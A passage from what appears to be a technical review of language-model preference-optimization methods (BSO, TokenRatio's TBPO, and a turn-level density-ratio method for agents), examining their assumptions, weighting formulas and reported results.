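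The best setting in the experiments was m = 30 with λ = 0.2 in the SBA generator. The published formula then gives a mixed pair a starting weight of about 10^15, compared with 0.5 for a pair of two safe responses. Unless the code also clips the ratio, the gradient of any batch that contains a mixed pair will come almost entirely from that pair, and only the limit on the gradient's overall size keeps the step small. BSO still scored higher than SafeDPO and three other methods on both helpfulness and harmlessness, for models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Its lead was smaller for the larger model, and both scores collapsed when λ rose to 0.6 or more.

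*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares tokens instead of whole responses. Its method, TBPO, assumes that the t-th token of the chosen response beats the t-th token of the rejected one with a Bradley–Terry probability. The two tokens follow different prefixes (the text written so far), so the partition functions no longer cancel, and the ratio of the tokens' optimal probabilities contains an extra factor, Z(rejected prefix) / Z(chosen prefix). One version of TBPO trains a small additional network to predict log Z for each prefix. The other scores each token by its advantage, which is how much better the token is than the reference model's average choice at that point. This replaces the factor with a difference between two KL divergences.

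The token labels are an assumption, since people judged only the complete responses. If the preferred answer begins "The capital is" and the other "I believe that", TBPO treats "The" as having beaten "I". The additional network takes the prefixes as input, and a prefix often reveals which response it belongs to. The network could therefore learn to predict the label by itself, leaving less for the policy to learn. The paper reports better alignment, steadier training and more varied output than DPO and earlier token-level methods on instruction following, dialogue and summaries.

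*Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts DIL to agents, which work through a task in several turns and receive feedback from their environment after each. The density ratio of a whole attempt is the product of its turns' ratios. The method raises each turn's ratio to a power ω, which is higher for turns where the reference model gave its own tokens a low average probability. Training then concentrates on these more uncertain turns.

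If the weighted ratio matched its target exactly, the optimal policy would still be the expert's. But to get a loss they can compute, Zhao and colleagues assume that the expert gives the chosen action a probability close to 1 at every turn. This is reasonable when only one tool call can work, but not when an agent can phrase its reasoning in many ways. They also use failed attempts in place of samples from the reference model, as DIL does with rejected responses. The failures do come from the reference model here, but leaving out its successes again changes the ratio being estimated, here to one of experts to failures. They report results competitive with existing alignment methods on simulated housework, science experiments and questions that require several searches.
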